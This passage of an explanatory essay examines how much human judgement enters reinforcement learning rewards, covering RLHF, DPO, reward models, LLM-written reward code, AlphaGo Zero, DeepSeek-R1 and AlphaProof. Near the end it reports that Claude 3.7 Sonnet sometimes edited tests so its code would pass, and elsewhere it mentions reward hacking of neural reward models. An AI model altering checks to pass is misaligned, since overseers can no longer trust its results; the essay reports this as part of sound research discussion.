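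The bound also has to count the length of any rules in the environment that depend on what the designer wants, such as the pole task's stopping rules, which sit in the simulator's code. The same goes for any file that the reward function reads. A pass-or-fail reward for 10,000 maths problems may need only a few lines of code, but it also needs 10,000 answers. If the code uses a trained neural network, the bound has to include whatever people put into that network.

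The choice of tasks also carries information. Wang and colleagues picked one problem out of 1,209, a choice that can convey up to 10.2 bits, more than twice as much as the answer to the sail problem. They ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied during an earlier training run on all 1,209, so the choice also depended on the answers to the other problems. The choice seems to have mattered little here, since almost any problem the model could sometimes solve worked about as well.

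**Tuning** adds human judgement whenever a person compares results and keeps the best. Choosing among 16 finished runs conveys up to 4 bits, and among seven learning rates up to 2.8. If people revise the reward and restart training from scratch each time, only the final version counts towards L. If the same network keeps training through the revisions, as OpenAI Five's did, every version it trained on counts.

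For language models, the starting model is by far the largest channel. The clearest evidence comes from training with rewards that contain no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, reports that one maths model gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard test when its rewards were random, against 29.1 points when they were correct. Models from two other families improved little or got worse. Researchers have offered three explanations: a detail of the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already has, the model had seen the test problems before, or strong models suffer less from random rewards. The second has some support. Given the first 60% of each test problem, the maths model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a comparable model from another family.

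In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated problems, so familiarity with the test can't be the whole explanation. They compared two versions of one language model, saved shortly before and shortly after its developers began training it on more carefully selected text. Both versions then trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards, so any difference in their gains must come from the models. When the later version had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9.

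The prompt mattered too. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. However, identifying the best run requires the correct answers, so that choice can supply up to 5 bits of the information that the random rewards left out.

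These results make it risky to conclude that a reward taught a model anything just because the model improved. In Wang and colleagues' study, training with no reward, only a term that encouraged varied output, raised the maths model's score by 27.4 points. Most of such a model's mathematical knowledge comes from text that people wrote for other purposes, which is a vast human input but not supervision by whoever wrote the reward.

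## Rewards produced by neural networks

For many tasks nobody can write a good scoring rule. Most people can tell a helpful answer from an unhelpful one, but few could turn the difference into code. Developers instead collect human judgements, train a neural network to predict them, and use the output of this **reward model** as the reward. The model can score millions of attempts with nobody present, but according to Premise 4 of the critics' argument, the judgement still belongs to the people whose judgements it learned to predict. The difficulty with this premise is that a reward model also scores behaviour that no person has seen.

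### From a comparison to a reward

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) usually works in three steps:

1. The policy produces some behaviour, and a person looks at two pieces of it, A and B, and picks the better one.
2. Supervised learning fits a reward model, r, whose scores predict such choices.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn high scores from r.

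Step 2 needs a formula that turns two scores into a prediction. The usual one is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Suppose that in clip A the phone robot rolls up to the window, and in clip B it moves back and forth halfway along the corridor. An untrained reward model happens to score A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, so it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability sigmoid(−0.5), or 0.38. The person picks A, which makes the loss −log 0.38, about 0.97. The loss falls fastest if A's score rises and B's score drops by equal amounts. The gradient for each score has size 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so if training could move the scores directly, one step of size 1 would take A to 1.12 and B to 0.38. This would raise the predicted probability to 0.68 and reduce the loss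 to 0.39. In practice, training adjusts the network's parameters, which also changes the scores of other clips, so a few hundred comparisons can produce a reward for behaviour that nobody has compared.

Step 2 is standard supervised learning, because each pair of clips is labeled with the person's choice. The policy never receives those labels. In step 3 it receives a number for what it did, as it would if a signal meter supplied the reward.

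The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. A comparison shows which of two clips is better, but not whether either is good.

### 700 comparisons for a robot, 5,500 for a game

Researchers had learned rewards from human ratings and comparisons before, but in simpler settings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep RL, with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure the results. Most of the judges were contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. They took three to five seconds per pair on average, and no experiment needed more than about five hours of their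 time.

The judges saw less than 1% of what the agents did. For the Atari games, they saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 of the 50 million steps the agents trained for, which is about 0.55%.

With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched ordinary RL with the built-in reward on all eight tasks. The games were harder. When Christiano and colleagues used simulated judges, which always preferred the clip with the higher built-in reward, the method came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong but never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human feedback mostly worked about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, and the agent trained on it failed to clear the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro, though, human feedback worked better than training a comparable algorithm on the game's score. The agent rarely managed to pass another car by chance, but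 people tended to reward any progress towards passing one.

The researchers also had to keep the agent from getting information about the task in other ways. The longer version of the paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), describes rules that end an episode when a robot falls over as a "subtle source of supervision". The team replaced those rules with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and blacked out the score on the Atari screens. In the pole-balancing example, too, the stopping rules contained most of the human judgement.

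The appendix also prints the instructions given to the contractors who served as judges. For a one-legged robot, they were told to prioritise movement to the right and use the height of the robot's centre as a tiebreaker. For a four-legged one, standing upright came first. That instruction was such useful reward shaping that real judges clearly outperformed simulated ones on the task. Because the contractors were applying the researchers' criteria, the researchers' judgement reached the network through other people.

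### From robots to language models

A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), pointed out that if the agent explores badly, its clips all look alike, and people can't convey much by choosing between them. It added human demonstrations to address this problem.

The method then spread to language models, where developers used it for summaries, translation and following instructions. Here a piece of behaviour is an answer y to a prompt x. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned from good example answers, the reference model π_ref. The reward for an answer is then

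r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The second term, weighted by β, lowers the reward when the policy makes an answer much more likely than the reference model does. This penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. RLHF remains in use, now often alongside other kinds of reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a recipe in which RLHF is the first of several reinforcement learning stages.

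### The same comparisons without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the fact that the reward above has a known best policy:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean adding up every possible answer, which is impractical. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

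r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when the preference formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)))

The policy itself now predicts the human choices, and training minimises −log P directly. Suppose β is 0.5, the reference model gives answer A a probability of 10% and answer B 20%, and a person prefers A. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves A to 20% and B to 10%, P rises to 2/3 and the loss falls to 0.41.

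Rafailov and colleagues found direct preference optimization (DPO) at least as effective as RLHF for controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Both methods learn from the same human comparisons. If a developer can remove the reinforcement learning and still get the behaviour people preferred, the supervision lay in the comparisons. A comparison is still a weaker label than a correct answer, because it shows only which of two answers a person liked better, and both may be poor.

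Many developers kept the longer route, although Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both routes end at the same policy under idealised conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards. They also point out that, by the data-processing inequality, a reward model can lose information from the comparisons, but neither it nor new text from the policy can add information about human preferences.

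In their summarising experiments, the longer route nevertheless worked better. Both routes used the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm. In the shorter route, the policy learned directly from the comparisons. In the longer one, it wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the policy learned from the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. The longer route won more often, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without any new human data, it could also improve a policy already trained with DPO.

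Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. In a maze, for instance, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the goal without crossing a wall beats everything else, while a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries nearly as well as a large one. They present this explanation only as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Whatever the cause, the improvement in quality came from computation on a fixed set of human choices.

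### A language model as the judge

A language model can make the comparisons instead of a person. A developer writes some principles and gives them to the model with two answers, and the model picks one. The developer then uses its choices to train a reward model or a policy in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as "only weak supervision from humans", in the form of a written rubric.

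The supervision is weak because people write very little, but what they write still sets the goal of training. A developer who wanted blunt answers instead of tactful ones would have to rewrite the rubric, which might change nearly all the choices that depended on it. The judging model also relies on earlier human judgements, because developers had already trained it on human feedback to follow instructions. That feedback contributed to its ability to apply a rubric, though the people who gave it knew nothing about the new one.

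### Reward code written by language models

Language models can also write the reward function as ordinary code, an approach that goes back to *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The system gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and asked for 16 reward functions. It trained a policy on each, kept the best, and sent GPT-4 a summary of the training statistics with a request for improvements. It did this for five rounds in each of five separate runs, producing up to 400 candidates per task.

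Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks with rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 in the other, or 83% overall. Most of them correlated only weakly with the human rewards, and a few correlated negatively but worked much better, so Eureka was not just copying what experts had written.

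It still needed a fitness function to pick the best candidate, and people had written one for every task. For the 20 two-handed tasks, this function only checked for success. The language model therefore wrote the kind of advice that OpenAI Five's designers had written by hand, while people still defined the goal. When Ma and colleagues wanted a humanoid to run in a way the fitness function didn't capture, a person typed corrections between rounds. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting run, although it was a little slower.

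Later systems have mostly changed how the search works. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises the candidates as a tree and tests the method on 17 control tasks, while *MLREF* (2026) focuses on reusing modules. The gains are uneven. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used small grid worlds in which an agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one, success rose from 2.3% with only the sparse reward to 97.6% after a language model had written and revised extra rewards. In another, where the agent has to avoid lava, the model's first draft reduced average success from 64.4% to 38.2%, though individual runs varied widely. Much of the benefit of revision came from a list of typical mistakes the researchers had put in the prompt.

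### What people supplied to the Reward Design Agent

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, address a blind spot in Eureka, which revises its rewards without ever looking at the behaviour. Their system uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks, write several reward functions, watch videos of the trained policies, score each subtask and revise the code. They tried it on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as plugging in a charger, and on four whole-body tasks for a humanoid. Success means passing the benchmark's own check. Alignment is a rating by another model, GPT-4.1, of how well a video matches the instruction. These are the averages for the tabletop tasks:

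| Reward | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 1 for success | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Hand-written, with intermediate rewards | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |

On the humanoid tasks, human-designed rewards scored 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success, while the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 and 0.42. Eureka succeeded slightly more often than the Reward Design Agent but scored 0.47 for alignment, partly because its humanoid threw a package it was supposed to push.

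People still supplied a good deal:

- They wrote the instructions. The humanoid benchmark had none, so Lee and colleagues composed them to capture what its designers intended.
- They wrote the success checks. A package counts as delivered within 0.1 metres of its destination, for example. The prompts ask for a large reward when the check passes, and in the first draft for the charger task this term has a weight of 8, against 6.8 for the other seven terms together.
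- They built the simulators, including rules such as ending a run when the humanoid's pelvis drops below half a metre, and chose which variables the reward code could use.
- They wrote general advice into the prompts, which ask for natural behaviour and give crawling as an example of an unintended strategy.
- They chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the number of rounds, none of which says much about the task.

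In the package task, a language model may also have added a requirement that people left out. At first the humanoid delivered the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 marked this down because one of its own subtasks was to place both hands on the box, and it rewrote the code so that pushing earned no reward unless both hands were touching it. Lee and colleagues quote the instruction in two forms, and only one mentions hands. If the system received the other, people specified the task, but GPT-5 supplied part of the method from what it had learned about how people push boxes.

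### Scores for behaviour nobody judged

All these systems still use people's judgement about the task, but they collect it at an earlier stage, and developers can then use it many times. Suppose somebody secretly reversed every answer in a set of comparisons. The preference formula is symmetrical, so if r was the best fit to the original answers, −r is the best fit to the reversed ones. The policy would then learn to do what the judges liked least. If the network had removed the need for human judgement, reversing the answers would make no difference.

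The objection is that a reward model mostly scores behavior nobody has judged, which made up more than 99% of the agent's experience in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Those scores may depend on something other than the human judgments. Suppose people compare clips of the phone robot in a corridor with the window at the right-hand end. One reward model learns to reward moving right, and another learns to reward getting closer to the window. Both predict every human choice. In a corridor with the window on the left, they reward opposite moves. The comparisons don't show which is correct, so the network's structure and starting parameters determine which one is learned.

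Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, each on a sample from the same set of comparisons, and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The starting parameters also matter in practice, because developers normally build a reward model from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. They used each reward model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. One developer had trained a reward model from each family on the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love"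 highest, while the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues traced this difference to the original language models, before any training on preferences.

This is good evidence that a reward can contain values the judges didn't supply. People wrote the text those values came from, but they didn't write it as judgements for the developer. That part of the reward therefore isn't supervision by source, unless the developer chose the language model for its values.

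Reward models also make more mistakes on unfamiliar material. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an accuracy of 72.3% when prompts and answers both resemble the training data, and average falls of 24.9% and 11.8% on two sets of competition maths problems. Some do better, and *OpenReward* (2025) reports competitive results on benchmarks that barely overlap with its training data. People also want different things. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts whose users preferred different styles of answer, and even the best model picked the answer that suited the user only 49.27% of the time.

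All of this is also true of supervised learning in general. A network trained on 500 floor plans marked by surveyors can mark a 501st that no surveyor has marked, and it may get it wrong, but its training was still supervised. The purpose of learning from labels is to generalise to new cases, so doing so doesn't show that the labels have stopped mattering. Still, "reused" is too strong a word for scores far from anything people judged.

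Training changes a policy to earn higher scores from the reward model, even where those scores are mistaken. In one test with simulated judges, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some of the resulting Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally over and over. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

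Another precaution is to keep the policy near what people have judged. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or made it collapse, so its RLHF stage uses only prompts from the reward model's training data. That stage also leaves out maths and competitive programming, where automatic checks can give a more reliable reward. In early experiments that included maths prompts, the model's score on a competition maths test fell by 2%.

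## Rewards from game results, tests and measurements

A reward model is built from people's opinions of behaviour, but in some of the best-known deep RL systems, nobody judges any attempt. The reward is the result of a game, a match with an answer key, a proof checker's verdict or an instrument reading. These systems are the strongest cases against the critics, because the reward can be very simple and the learner can become better at the task than anyone who worked on it.

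### AlphaGo Zero and its 4.9 million games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to control more of it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It had first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation and learned, in their words, "without any supervision or use of human data".

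Its reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A neural network takes in the board and its recent history, and returns a probability p for every move and a value v, which forecasts the result. The network starts with random parameters. Training then repeats five steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move. U is a bonus that grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search visits it.
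2. **Play.** Early in the game, the program picks a move with probability π, in proportion to how often the search visited it. After 30 moves, it always picks the most visited one.
3. **Score.** The game ends when both players pass, one side resigns or the players reach 722 moves. The code then works out the winner and records the result, z, as 1 or −1.
4. **Learn.** Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. This moves v towards the actual result and p towards the search's choices.
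5. **Replace.** After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and takes over the self-play if it wins more than 55% of them.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, but B turns out better, so the search visits A 400 times and B 1,200 times. The target π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The second part of the loss is 0.81 at first and falls to 0.56 once p matches π.

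Step 4 looks just like supervised learning, because every position comes with a target for the move and another for the result. AlphaGo Zero's targets are very close to labels, but a search program produced them. In pole balancing, by contrast, people wrote the reward and there are no labels.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but was first trained on human games and relied partly on hand-written features. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

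AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some that nobody had known. It was late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. A program that had learned from people would be unlikely to learn them so late.

### What people gave AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of Go that the program used, meaning everything someone would have to replace for it to learn a different game. The table adds the search method, which they don't count as knowledge of Go.

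| What people supplied | What it provides | Is it advice on how to play? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Legal moves, their effects and the end of the game | No, it defines the game |
| A scoring convention | A winner for every finished game | Only about when to stop |
| Input in the shape of the board | Which points are neighbours | A weak hint |
| Rotations and reflections | Which positions are equivalent | A weak hint that follows from the rules |
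| The search method and its settings | A way of looking ahead | Yes, but for games in general |

Human Go players finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them, and their rules don't always give a definite score if play stops before the boundaries are settled. The team used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which treats every stone left on the board as alive and so gives a computable result for any final position. Mathewson cites this choice as a human decision hidden inside a very simple reward. It affects play slightly, since a program that passes before capturing its opponent's dead stones may lose points for them. But he notes that the rule sets agree in most cases, and the team used Chinese rules for its evaluation games.

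The search method matters much more to the program's strength. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the finished program rated 5,185. Its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. People therefore supplied a very powerful search method but hardly any knowledge about Go. *Mastering the Game of Go* also reports that the program could consider every legal move, including moves that fill in a player's own safe spaces, which all earlier programs had ruled out.

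*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) supports this reading. It describes AlphaZero, which used a similar but more general algorithm to reach superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, given only the rules of each game. The search would probably have needed rewriting for chess if it had contained much advice about Go.

DeepMind chose AlphaGo Zero's goal, though it didn't invent it. The reward is the same for a win by half a point as for a win by fifty, and one game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself after 70 hours of training ended in a half-point win. Someone who wanted large wins would have to change the reward, although the board and the rules would stay the same. AlphaGo Zero's goal is therefore supervised by source, while its play is almost unsupervised.

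In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe superhuman performance "with no human input" as a long-standing ambition of AI research and call the program a significant step towards it. This claim is more careful than "without any supervision" and fits the evidence better. Silver and Hassabis also hoped to apply similar techniques to protein folding, energy use and new materials. Those fields have no rulebook that defines winning, so someone would have to write the test for success.

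### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the answer key

Maths problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests are close to games in this respect. A reward computed by this kind of automatic check is called a **verifiable reward**.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used verifiable rewards to teach a language model to reason. They started from a model that had only learned to predict text, and showed it no worked solutions. A short template told it to write out its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned the sum of two rewards with equal weight:

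- **Accuracy.** For maths, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For programming, a compiler runs the model's code on test cases.
- **Format.** The model earns a reward for putting its reasoning between the markers.

Neither part scores the content of the reasoning. The team avoided neural reward models for these problems because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

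The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. The model writes 16 answers, and answer i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. Each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its weight is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The format reward also stops affecting the weights once every answer follows the format, because it adds the same amount to each.

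Two further terms limit the updates. One caps how much the model can gain from changing an answer's probability in a single round. The other penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, which the team replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's accuracy. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its work, although nobody had trained it on examples chosen to teach that.

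It had probably seen such examples anyway. Its starting model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including much maths and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained many traces of reasoning and that some pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. They suggest that this exposure let the starting model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. This matters because, under the GRPO formula, a model that always fails gets no signal.

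### Who wrote the answers

*DeepSeek-R1* presents its method as removing the need for "human-labeled reasoning trajectories". This is accurate for the reasoning, but the reference answers are still labels, and a supervised learner would train on the same pairs of questions and answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, however, never received the reference answer, only a score based on it.

Guo and colleagues list about 80,000 reasoning problems in their reinforcement learning data, in four groups:

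- **Maths (26,000).** These come from exams and competitions, whose setters had written them to test people. The team left out proofs because it is hard to check them automatically.
- **Science (22,000).** These are multiple-choice questions, mostly in chemistry and biology.
- **Programming (17,000).** These are competition problems with hidden tests. The team also used 8,000 bug-fixing tasks based on real reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with unit tests to check the repairs.
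- **Logic (15,000).** Some are brain teasers from the web, and others are puzzles that a program generates, so nobody has to write down each answer.

Language models can help write the checks too. DeepSeek also collected about 7,700 contest problems whose original tests were not public, and had an earlier model write programs to generate new tests. The team then checked these tests against past contest entries, discarding any that rejected a correct entry and selecting ones that caught faulty entries.

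Using an answer key as a reward involves human judgement even when the answers are matters of fact, such as the value of 17 × 23, because someone has to decide to reward a correct answer and ignore everything else about the response. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its reward did not discourage either.

To make a model that people would enjoy using, DeepSeek had to add more human input. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more. The team added a reward for sticking to one language, even though this made the model slightly less accurate, and used reward models for helpfulness and safety. The answer key had already trained the previous model to be accurate, and accuracy on the AIME fell to 59.0% after the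 first stage and ended at 79.8%, barely higher than before. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, which the answer key did not measure, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

A proof checker can confirm a proof of something nobody had proved before, because it checks each step and doesn't need a reference solution. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs, and a small program at its core, the kernel, verifies every step.

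*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. The state is the list of facts established so far and goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a line of code that takes the proof one step further. An attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out.

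Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a shorter proof has a higher return. If a tactic splits the goal into separate parts, the return counts only the longest part. For example, if the remaining eight tactics are split evenly between two parts, the return from that point is −4, but if they are split into one and seven, it is −7. Hubert and colleagues point out that adding up all the tactics would have been more natural, but they liked the incentive to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The reward therefore still contains a small human preference about what a proof should look like.

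AlphaProof also learned from human examples, unlike AlphaGo Zero:

1. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then learned to imitate people through ordinary supervised learning, from about 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic a person had used there. These came from Mathlib, a shared library of Lean proofs.
3. In the main stage, it tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

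A Gemini-based model produced those 80 million statements by translating about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A wrong translation could still be useful for training. If it made the statement false, the system could learn from disproving it.

Mistranslation matters a lot when somebody wants the answer to a particular question, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Experts therefore translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of further training on variants of each one. It and another system, which handled the geometry problem, scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold. This was the first medal-level result by an AI system, and later systems have done much better.

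A proof checker can completely replace the human judge of proofs, which an answer key can't do. But it can't determine which theorems are worth proving. Hubert and colleagues name mathematical taste, interestingness and beauty as open research questions.

### The people who write tasks and rubrics

By 2026, companies were using reinforcement learning to train models for much more than maths and code. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel calls it the main way AI models have been improving. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, an automatic check finds the good ones, and training makes those more likely. As with GRPO, this works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so companies also buy examples from experts.

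Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up rubrics. Companies supplying this work advertise for Word specialists to turn old documents into polished files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write up market research. He puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects it to reach tens of billions soon. The essay gives no source for these figures, so they are best treated as estimates from a well-connected observer.

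An earlier report, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025), supports the general picture, though not the totals. It found that AI labs were hiring people with science PhDs to write difficult questions, answers and rubrics, and that this was bringing huge amounts of business to the recruiting firms Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake. It also describes how OpenAI gathered more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. HealthBench measures models rather than training them, but rubrics can also be used for training.

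A rubric lists what a good answer should contain. For a question about sudden chest pain, a physician might give five points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, two for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus four for suggesting that the patient wait until morning. A language model then checks each answer against the list and adds up the points. The scores depend on the physician's judgement even though no physician reads the answers.

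Some reports suggest that very little human input is enough. Dylan Patel and AJ note that Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers for one stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning. The questions had to be new to the model, hard but within its reach, and spread across a broad mix of subjects, so choosing them took a lot of work and computing power. In a further stage, the team trained the model on more than 20 kinds of task, with rewards from fixed rules, from a language model comparing the answer with a reference, and from a language model judging without one. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power matter, rather than large-scale human annotation.

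This may not contradict Dwarkesh Patel's estimate. Schools and competitions have spent decades writing maths problems with answers, and a lab can collect them cheaply. Nobody has built a similar collection of marked exercises in drafting securities filings, so labs have to pay for them. Counting the people a lab hires will therefore understate the human input to maths training, because most of that work was done before the lab existed.

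Automatic checks also need people to look after them. Dylan Patel and AJ report that Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests so that its code would pass. Anthropic reduced this behaviour in the next generation, partly by improving the training environments and clarifying the rewards.

### "Era of Experience" and rewards from the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) want AI to rely much less on human opinion. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that AI agents will soon learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, and that this experience will far exceed the human data used in today's systems.

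Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, such as by approving a cake recipe after only reading it. They prefer a *grounded* reward, which measures the consequences, such as a report from somebody who has eaten the cake. They argue that prejudgement limits performance because an agent can't discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate. AlphaGo Zero supports their argument, since it came to prefer corner sequences that no human expert knew.

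The cake example also shows that a grounded reward can still come from a person. "Tasty" is the eater's opinion of the cake, not a judgment of the recipe. Silver and Sutton accept this and treat people as part of the agent's environment. They list many other possible signals, including heart rate, exam results, profit, energy use and carbon dioxide levels.

People have to decide which measurements an agent should try to increase, and by how much, because no instrument can determine this. Google's AlphaChip, which helps to design computer chips, uses a reward built from measurements. According to Dylan Patel and AJ, the reward combines wire length, congestion and density, and the engineers set the weights after extensive experiments, according to the trade-offs they wanted. Although geometry determines how long the wires are, the engineers decided how much extra wire would be acceptable in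 exchange for less congestion. The program reduced the wire length in one of Google's chips by 6.2%.

Silver and Sutton propose letting users make such choices while the agent learns. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and combine the relevant measurements into one reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. Users would also report how satisfied they are. The agent would learn to increase the current reward in an inner loop, while the network would adjust that reward in an outer loop to increase the user's satisfaction.

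Suppose the fitness reward is steps divided by 10,000 plus hours of sleep divided by 8. An agent talks its user into a late walk, and the user takes 6,000 more steps but sleeps two hours less. The steps add 0.6 to the reward and the lost sleep subtracts 0.25, so the agent gains 0.35 and will suggest more late walks. The user complains, and the network triples the weight on sleep. The same walk now changes the reward by 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the agent stops suggesting it.

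Silver and Sutton hope that a few complaints could direct a great deal of learning in this design. They add in a footnote that the user's feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, and the measurements as a means of achieving it. On that reading, the scheme is supervised by source at the top level, regardless of how many instruments it uses at lower levels.

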